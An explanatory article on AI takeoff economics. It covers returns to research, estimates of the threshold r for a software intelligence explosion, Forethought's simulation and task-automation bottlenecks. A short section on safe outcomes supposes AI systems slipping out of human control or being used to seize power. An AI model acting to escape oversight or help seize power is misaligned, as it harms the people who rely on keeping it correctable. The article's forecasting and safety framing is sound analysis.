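# Returns to Resources During an AI Takeoff and the Chances of a Safe Outcome

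## Resources, returns and takeoff: the basic terms

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating much of AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. Economists and forecasters ask how much further progress a developer gets during that period from another unit of computing power ("compute"), data, research labour, money or time. AI systems would by then be doing much of the work of building their successors. The takeoff could pass in months if each improvement brings the next one sooner, but it could take many years or stall if each makes the next harder to find. Its length affects whether people have time to find dangerous faults in these systems, and whether rival companies and governments have time to reach agreements.

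### What goes into a model

To develop a new model, human researchers think of better designs and training methods, write the code and judge which results to believe. They test their ideas on experimental compute, the chips that run trial versions. They then use training compute to produce the final model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of data. Running the finished model requires inference compute, whether it answers customers' questions or works as an AI researcher.

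In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. They found no public data on the inference compute that companies use for research.

Research yields algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It doubles when the same result takes half the compute. One measure is the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency. This measure is narrow because it covers only one skill and one small, old model, and they say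 that a fuller account would also cover what models can do in practice and how the gains vary with scale.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Tom Davidson built his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, around this quantity. In his framework, the effective compute of the largest training run is the product of algorithm quality, operations per dollar and dollars spent, so doubling all three raises it eightfold.

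Money therefore works indirectly, by buying chips, data and researchers as fast as anyone can supply them. It can't as easily shorten the time it takes to run experiments and get finished models to users. Davidson lists his model's neglect of such delays among its limitations.

### What another unit buys

The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by one percent and all other inputs stay fixed. If *Y* is the output, *X* is the input and *Y* = *X*<sup>*a*</sup>, the elasticity is *a*.

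If a lab that finds 100 improvements a year doubles its researchers but buys no more chips, an elasticity of 0.5 means it now finds about 141. Returns are diminishing, because each added researcher contributes less than the one before. With an elasticity of 1 it finds 200, so returns are constant, and with an elasticity of 1.5 it finds about 283, so returns are increasing. Returns to researchers alone can be diminishing even when returns to all resources together are constant. For example, if researchers and chips each have an elasticity of 0.5, a lab that doubles both also doubles its improvements. An elasticity that holds for today's mix of researchers and chips may no longer hold once a lab has multiplied one of them by a hundred.

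All of this concerns what an extra researcher adds this year. Whether this year's discoveries make next year's easier or harder to find is a separate question, though arguments about takeoff often confuse the two. Suppose a lab of fixed size raises algorithmic efficiency by 10% in its first month. If every further 10% also takes a month, efficiency grows exponentially. If each step takes a tenth longer than the last, progress slows. If each step takes a tenth less time, the steps last 1 month, 0.9 months, 0.81 months and so on, and their total never exceeds ten months. Mathematically, efficiency would then become infinite within the year, but a real lab would reach some limit first.

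A lab can gain a lot from doubling its staff and still slow down when its staff stays constant, because it has already made the easy discoveries. This is normal outside AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. In AI, better algorithms also improve the AI systems that do research, so the effective workforce can grow along with the discoveries even if the lab hires nobody. Whether that growth outpaces the rising difficulty of new discoveries depends largely on the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

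### Takeoff and acceleration

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines takeoff as the period from the Automated Coder, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses human experts in every field.

Other definitions of takeoff use different start and end points, so their durations are not directly comparable. Davidson counts from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, counts from human-level AI to a radically superintelligent one. According to Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Davidson's best guess for his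 own interval was 3 years. His best guess was under a year for the interval from AI that matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to superintelligence, which is close to Bostrom's. His forecasts can therefore sound cautious or alarming depending on the starting point, though both figures are his judgments, informed by the same simulation, whose inputs he largely had to guess.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. A company that triples its chips and sees faster progress has not shown self-sustaining acceleration, since the extra chips may account for the whole speedup. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration driven by better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" on its own only for the mathematical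 extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, as in the lab with the shrinking steps.

Acceleration also differs from automation. Even if an AI could do everything human researchers do at the same cost, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of making discoveries rose fast enough. Acceleration could also begin while people still did part of the work. It could be temporary, because elasticities change as a lab runs short of one input or nears the best possible version of some algorithm.

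Many writers call some or all of this "recursive self-improvement", but the phrase has too many meanings to be useful in an argument. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has catalogued its uses. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help to make better models. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while Favaro and Clark mean improvement that runs with full autonomy. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" version, in which a system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals.

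A lab can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. A lab whose engineers use AI to write training code already meets the loosest one. A fully automated lab whose progress was slowing would meet Favaro and Clark's definition but not Lambert's. Related terms are no more settled. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) reviewed the literature from the 1960s onward and found that most of its terms were used only by the person who coined them. He and his co-authors stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is, which can be answered with a number.

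### Where the question came from

In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would then follow, and that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). His better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he added, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

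"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine might design a successor that is only a little better, which designs one better by even less, and intelligence could level off. Good did not argue for the assumption he needs to rule this out, which is something like what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

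In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recast takeoff as an investment problem, asking what return a system gets when it reinvests its cognitive gains in further gains. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. In Chicago in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the same *k* had come from prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on its return.

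Yudkowsky then described three views of AI in the same terms. In a "fizzle", returns are well below 1, because most search problems demand exponentially more computing for each further gain. In "combustion", returns are slightly above 1, and AI raises world growth gradually, much as science and trade have done. The case for an "explosion", which he defended, is that an AI can reinvest in its own hardware and algorithms, whereas humans have never been able to enlarge or speed up their brains. He also pointed to evolution, which did not need exponentially longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than it had needed for the previous step, though he called his version of this argument incredibly oversimplified. These arguments did not establish the size of the return, which he presented as an open problem. He asked each side to write down a curve that historical evidence could contradict.

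Bostrom gave the debate its best-known formula a year later:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply past the "crossover", the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall, for instance because a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet or move to far more hardware.

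Grace found the case for a fast takeoff weak. She objected that gains of this sort come only once, and that developers would probably have used them up before AI reached human level. Evidence since then supports her on the gains from reading, at least, because companies trained language models on much of the web while those models were still far below human experts. She also showed that a feedback loop has little effect before crossover. If Google makes web search 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement comes about 0.05% faster.

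The ratio also leaves open whether progress gets harder, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses simple algebra to show why this matters. Suppose effort grows in proportion to intelligence, because the system works on itself. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Benthall gives reasons why recalcitrance might rise, such as the exhaustion of easy discoveries, but doesn't measure how fast it rises, so his conclusion that people should worry about other things goes further than his algebra supports. Even the exponential case, which he and Bostrom treat as an explosion, falls just short of self-sustaining acceleration, because its growth rate is constant and self-sustaining acceleration requires a rising one.

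The economist Robin Hanson objected to the idea that a takeoff could happen in one place. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints a passage in which Hanson compares the standard story to a comic-book plot. In that story, a small team finds one big innovation, and within days or months its AI outgrows the rest of the world economy. Hanson lists fifteen arguments against this, including that the overall architecture of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, that better hardware seems to drive progress in algorithms, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. If progress is the sum of many small contributions from across an economy, no single project should be able to out-innovate everyone else combined.

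Hanson accepts that growth could become very fast. Yudkowsky cites 1998 work in which Hanson predicts that the world economy will come to double in between a month and a year. Hanson's objection is strongest against a team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. It is weaker against a large company that can run very many AI researchers on its own chips, because such a company could make the many small contributions itself. His remark about hardware has held up better, since it anticipates the current dispute over whether AI researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments.

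### What counts as a safe outcome

A takeoff ends safely if people keep control of the AI systems, nobody uses them to cause a catastrophe, and no person, company or government uses them to seize power. Good's proviso about docility deals only with control. A perfectly obedient AI could still help its owner build a weapon or stage a coup. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that a century of technological progress in a few years would bring. The outcome also depends on more than speed. Yudkowsky, for example, thought that even a very fast takeoff could turn out well or badly, depending on the AI's goals.

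Returns affect the chances of a safe outcome mainly by changing how long the takeoff lasts. High returns make it short, which leaves fewer months to study systems at one level of capability before stronger ones replace them. A long takeoff is also risky, because the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe, applies over more months. Safety research can lower the hazard, but it needs researchers and chips that could otherwise go to making models more capable. Competition influences how much of the available time developers use. A company may be less willing to stop and check its work when a rival is a few weeks behind than when it has a year's lead. A pause adds time directly, but chips and ideas may accumulate during it and let capabilities jump when it ends.

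Researchers can measure the start of this chain because there are records of chips, spending and algorithmic efficiency. They have no such data for the end of it, since nobody has observed a takeoff, so every probability of catastrophe in this literature starts from someone's judgment.

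## Research on algorithms: when progress feeds itself

Many forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wrote it to describe the productivity of whole economies, and other researchers have since applied it to agriculture, medicine and computer hardware. For AI it reads

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is the research effort at a given moment and *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The left-hand side is the rate at which efficiency rises.

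The exponent *λ* (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to current research effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The exponent *β* (beta) describes how much harder discoveries become as efficiency rises. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

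$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

If *β* is zero, a lab of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If *β* is 0.5, the yearly percentage gain halves each time efficiency quadruples, so the lab must expand to keep up its old pace. A negative *β* would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *β* is above zero, because studies of past progress in software and AI imply that a workforce of constant size would make slower and slower progress.

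### The threshold for acceleration

Suppose that AI systems now do all the research and the lab's stock of chips stays fixed. If a discovery halves the compute that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of efficiency becomes proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Better algorithms raise the growth rate through *λ*, because they enlarge the workforce, and lower it through *β*, because the remaining discoveries are harder. Growth speeds up only if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues get the same condition by adding the elasticities of two feedback loops. Existing algorithms contribute to new ones directly, with an elasticity of 1 − *β*, and through the AI systems that do the research, with an elasticity of *λ*. Progress accelerates if the two elasticities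 sum to more than 1. By their rough calculation, the sum is below 1 today, when people still do much of the work.

By the same algebra, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>*β* − *λ*</sup> times as long as the one before. This equals 2<sup>*λ*(1/*r* − 1)</sup>, or 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> when *λ* = 1. The table shows the results for a lab whose first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings make its algorithms about a thousand times as efficient.

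| Return to research, *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 115% | 20.6 months |
| 1 | 100% | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 71% | 3.3 months |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first but more later. The first three doublings take 2.7 months at *r* = 1.2 and 3.5 months at *r* = 0.83, so people inside the lab might not notice for some time which case they were in. The whole series of doublings, however long, would fit into 9.2 months at *r* = 1.2 and 3.4 months at *r* = 2, though real algorithms would reach some limit before then.

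*r* determines whether progress speeds up, and *λ* affects how sharply. If *r* is 1.2 and *λ* is 0.3, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. The acceleration is still self-sustaining, but it takes twenty doublings for the pace to double.

The derivation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the research workforce, but the true effect could be smaller or larger. Researchers usually measure efficiency in training, whereas the size of the workforce depends on how much compute it takes to run a finished model. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model by only a factor of two to four. But a lab can also use the same gain to train a more capable model, which may be worth more than extra copies of the old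 one.

The equation also treats the number and quality of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The objection is strongest while AI systems still cannot do some research tasks, however much is spent on them. It is weaker once they match people at every task, which is the case the *r* threshold describes.

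### Estimating the return to research

Nobody can observe *r* in a fully automated lab, because none exists. Researchers infer it from periods in which people did the work. Suppose that efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>R</sub>. For the growth rate of efficiency to stay constant, the rise in *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> must exactly offset the fall in *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>. That requires *λg*<sub>R</sub> = *βg*<sub>A</sub>, and so

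$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

If a field's workforce doubles every two years and its efficiency doubles every year, *r* is 2.

The best-known estimates come from outside AI. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors, estimates *β* at about 3.1 for the productivity of the whole US economy, assuming *λ* is 1, which makes *r* about 0.32. If *r* were the same for AI research, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before, and progress would soon become very slow.

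*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalyzed the same data. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, so the simple ratio is 0.27. A fuller statistical fit gave about 0.25, but it could not rule out that *λ* was zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two series rise together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for telling *λ* and *β* apart. Bloom's low value of *r* is reasonable if growth in research drives growth in productivity, but the data give little independent support for that premise.

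The chess program Stockfish offers a better test, because its developers keep detailed records and their effort has risen and fallen. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of test runs completed each day and efficiency by playing strength, counting a gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. With 255 data points from 2013 to 2024, they estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This time they found a statistically significant effect of research input on progress (*p* = 0.004), though the developers may run more tests when ideas look promising, which would distort the result.

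The simple ratio would have given a very different answer for chess, an *r* of 2.4, since Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. The ratio is misleading here because cumulative research keeps growing even when yearly research does not. A team of constant size still makes discoveries, but its workforce growth is zero, so the ratio is undefined. The formula works well only if inputs have grown steadily for long enough that the research done in that time far exceeds all earlier research.

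For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had far less data. In each field they had one average rate of progress, which they compared with the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They began with a range of values for *r* from 0.03 to 37.5 and narrowed it with that one observation. Even the rate of progress could be a rough estimate. For SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, they combined a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for chips.

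Daniel Eth and Davidson made a similar comparison across several fields in a 2025 Forethought paper, which argued that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. Tadepalli summarises their range as 1 to 4 and also lists estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, including one for language models.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of *r* | Interval |
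|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | none given here |
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
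| Several software fields | Eth and Davidson | none | 1–4 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to route deliveries, and reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Tadepalli calculated the chess interval from the standard error.

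Most of the central estimates for software are above 1, but five of the eight intervals also include values below 1. The language-model estimate is the most relevant, and its whole interval lies above 1. Ho and Whitfill still don't consider it conclusive, and argue that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

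Some of the spread may be real, since chess engines and image classifiers need not have the same *r*, but some of it comes from the choice of inputs. Erdil and colleagues point out that a chess study could count the few people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count starts from a lower base and can grow much faster, which makes *r* look smaller. Researchers also borrow ideas from neighbouring fields, which a count of authors in their own field misses. Their compute for experiments was growing as well. Counting only people therefore overstates what research labour would achieve on fixed hardware, because some of the progress came from the added compute.

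### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers also disagree about the numerator, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. The 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 averages about 2.5-fold a year. The research institute Epoch AI found almost the same rate for computer vision between 2012 and 2022, a doubling every nine months. OpenAI also studied image recognition, but with the required performance held fixed, and found a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch's figure may be higher partly because researchers kept moving to larger computers, where nobody had yet looked for the easy improvements.

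These are all measures of training. Tadepalli argues that the cost of running a model matters more for a workforce of AI researchers, and prefers an estimate based on the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After adjusting for hardware improvements, those prices imply that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. That figure comes from a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli pools it with three estimates from training, which gives about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

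The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Efficiency has grown at almost the same rate, which is why Tadepalli's central estimate of *r* is 1.07, barely above the threshold. With the same staff growth, *r* would be about 0.5 if efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year and about 2.3 if it grew 7.5-fold. The two growth rates also come from different periods, because the price data run only from April 2024 to November 2025.

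Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and *r* was above 1 in 56% of them. An explosion in this model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and 49% of the simulations met both conditions. Of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency growth, 85% produced an explosion, compared with none in the bottom fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

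The measured rates also depend on what counts as a doubling. In the Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many AI researchers would. They start from Epoch's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to allow for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, and then halve it because more capable researchers are worth more than extra copies. The result is a doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year. Most of the gap between this figure and the 2.5-fold estimates comes from the definition of a doubling, not from disagreement about the pace of progress.

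### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden used the Jones equation to estimate how much progress better software could deliver after full automation. Their scenario starts when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They assume that the company's supply of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to understand new systems or check that they are safe.

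Research effort in the Forethought model combines labour *L* with compute for experiments *C*:

$$R = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$$

The median values are *α* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.25. If labour and compute grew together, *r* would be 0.6/0.25 = 2.4. With chips fixed, only labour grows, so the exponent falls to *λα* = 0.3 and *r* halves to 1.2. Some economists think a shortage of compute for experiments would slow research much more than this formula allows.

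Davidson and Houlden gave each of the simulation's four inputs a range of values. For the first three, they treated every doubling within the range as equally likely.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of parallel labour, *λα* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

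Davidson and Houlden used several rough guides to estimate the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole by a factor of 2 to 20, and the geometric mean of their answers corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software. When asked about each source of speed-up separately, they gave higher numbers, equivalent to 28-fold. The model's own formula gives 15-fold, because it assumes that 30 times as many researchers raise the pace only 2.8-fold, as they get in each other's way and share the same chips, and that thinking 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. All these figures are guesses, since nobody has had such a workforce.

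They derived *r* by adjusting Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because better training also produces more capable researchers, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. Then they lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger computers, which bring new improvements to find. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because they expected discoveries to have become harder by 2030, which left 1.2.

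The median therefore ends up close to the measured starting value only because the upward adjustments, which multiply it by 2.9, nearly cancel the downward ones, which divide it by 3.3. Most of these adjustments are judgments. Davidson and Houlden report about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up, which follows directly from their range for *r*, since 58% of it lies above 1. Without the last subtraction, the same method would have given about 74%. As a check, Forethought also estimates *r* from the cost of running models alone, without credit for greater capability, and gets a value between 1 and 2.

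The median value for the effect of parallel labour is 0.3, which means a lab that suddenly doubled its number of AI researchers would make software progress about 23% faster. This input affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

### How far software can improve

No algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, so efficiency gains must have a limit. Davidson and Houlden model this by lowering *r* by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency, until it reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after one sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. If it starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for more than half of the doublings. They acknowledge that the true path could be very different. Returns might collapse early if the remaining improvements need enormous experiments, or stay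 high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

Forethought estimated how much algorithms can still improve by comparing AI with the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations by one common estimate. If training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations, the AI learns about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, and algorithms have at least that much room to improve. To allow for uncertainty, Forethought uses a range of possible improvement from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

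Training could also become more efficient than human learning. The largest potential gain comes from using more data. Experiments on language models suggest a rule of thumb of about 20 pieces of training data for each adjustable number in the model. The brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> connections but takes in only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. If the same rule applied to brains, a model could match one with 10,000 to 100,000 times less training compute. Whether it does is very uncertain, and Davidson and Houlden allow for a gain as small as tenfold. They also include smaller gains from more relevant or better-presented study material, freedom from the brain's physical constraints, better learning algorithms and direct communication between AI systems.

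Multiplying the low ends of these factors gives about four powers of ten, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. They cut the upper figure to ten because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total distance to 6 to 16 powers of ten. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

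Measured progress covers only a small part of that distance. The largest gain Forethought found in Epoch's data was a hundredfold improvement for GPT-2 in three years. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software intelligence explosion would continue past a single tenfold gain in efficiency. Both positions go beyond the evidence, since a long record of gains can't show how many are left. The high estimate also requires several loosely known factors to all be large, and Davidson and Houlden single out the distance to the limit as especially uncertain.

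### Years of progress in one year

The results are measured in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more compute, so three years of progress from software alone require six years' worth of software improvements. Three years is the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, and also between that version and OpenAI's o3 model.

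The table compares their results with a simple calculation that uses the same range for the initial speed-up but then holds the pace constant, with no feedback and no limit.

| Progress achieved | Within | Chance in the simulation | Chance at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
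| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same with and without feedback. An initial speed-up of 6 is enough to fit three years of progress into one, and 60% of the assumed range lies above 6. Runs in which progress later accelerates roughly balance those in which it slows. So the main finding, that better software will probably compress more than three years of progress into one, depends mostly on guesses about the first jump in research speed. Feedback matters much more for the chance of a very short burst, as the four-month figures show.

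Davidson and Houlden tried two variations. In the first, the lab must retrain its models from scratch and shorten each training run as progress speeds up, which barely changes the results. In the second, AI assistance builds up over five years, with a higher *r* and more room for improvement because the simulation starts earlier. The chance of three years' progress in one year stays at about 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Forethought attributes the increase to the more aggressive inputs. The model leaves out growth in compute after automation, which would add to progress. It also leaves out changes in how much each doubling of effective compute improves capabilities, which could speed up or slow progress.

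### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project approached takeoff differently in their 2025 research for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. They relied less on estimates of *r* and more on how long human researchers would need, without AI help, to build superhuman AI. This method also requires estimating how much the AI available at each stage speeds up the research.

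If people alone would need five years for one stage and AI makes research ten times as fast, the stage takes six months. If the next stage would take people 20 years but AI by then makes research 100 times as fast, it takes about ten weeks. Progress accelerates when the speed-up grows faster than the amount of human work in each stage. This is the same comparison as between *λ* and *β*, but the forecaster makes it separately for each stage instead of assuming that one ratio applies throughout.

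In that research, as Forethought reports it, a "superhuman coder", which matches the best people at programming but has weaker research judgment, makes software progress 5 times as fast. A "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human researchers, makes it 417 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's starting point is closer to the coder, so their range of 2 to 32 does not contradict the figure of 417. The large increase from coder to researcher reflects the value of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Tadepalli's model does not treat taste beyond the human level separately and counts it only as greater efficiency.

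By a rough calculation in the Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the AI Futures Project's median scenario. So the two groups disagree more about the typical outcome than about which outcomes are possible. They also share some evidence. Davidson and Houlden based their initial speed-up partly on the AI Futures Project's interviews with researchers, who thought that a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them down by 40%.

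## When AI does only part of the research

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts once AI can do all of a company's research. Before that point, people still do some of the work, which can slow down the rest. If AI systems write and test code a thousand times as fast as engineers do, but people still choose which experiments to run, the company will soon spend most of its time waiting for those choices. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some tasks get cheaper, the tasks that have not improved make up a growing share of the total cost and eventually limit the overall rate of progress.

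### A ceiling on research effort

Tadepalli adds this effect to the Jones equation. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and a lab needs all of them. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. The lab's chips and human staff stay fixed.

The strength of the Baumol effect depends on *σ* (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If *σ* is zero, the lab must do its tasks in fixed proportions, and extra work on one is useless without extra work on the others. At higher values, more work on one task partly makes up for too little on another.

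Suppose AI labour became unlimited. The lab would move all its people to the tasks that AI can't do, and its research effort would rise to

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the same people could achieve alone, where *p* is the share of tasks that AI can do. If *σ* is zero and AI can do half the tasks, the result is 2, because people can spend twice as long on each task that remains. No number of chips could raise it further.

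| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if *σ* = 0 | Ceiling if *σ* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

Nobody has estimated *σ* for AI research, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. The table shows that a lab that has automated 90% of its tasks may be close to its ceiling or very far from it, depending on *σ*.

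### Why a lab needs both kinds of progress

A lab with 100 researchers might have enough chips to run AI labour worth another 900. If AI can do half the tasks and *σ* is 0.61, the lab gets as much done as about 420 people would without AI. Efficiency gains alone could raise that to at most about 590, even if they made the supply of AI labour unlimited.

If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the lab gets as much done as 1,000 people, which is all the labour it has. Raising the share to 95% adds nothing, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks. The lab's research workforce stays the same size while discoveries keep getting harder, so its progress slows even as AI becomes more capable.

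In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to exceed 1. Efficiency returns are Tadepalli's version of the return to research. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

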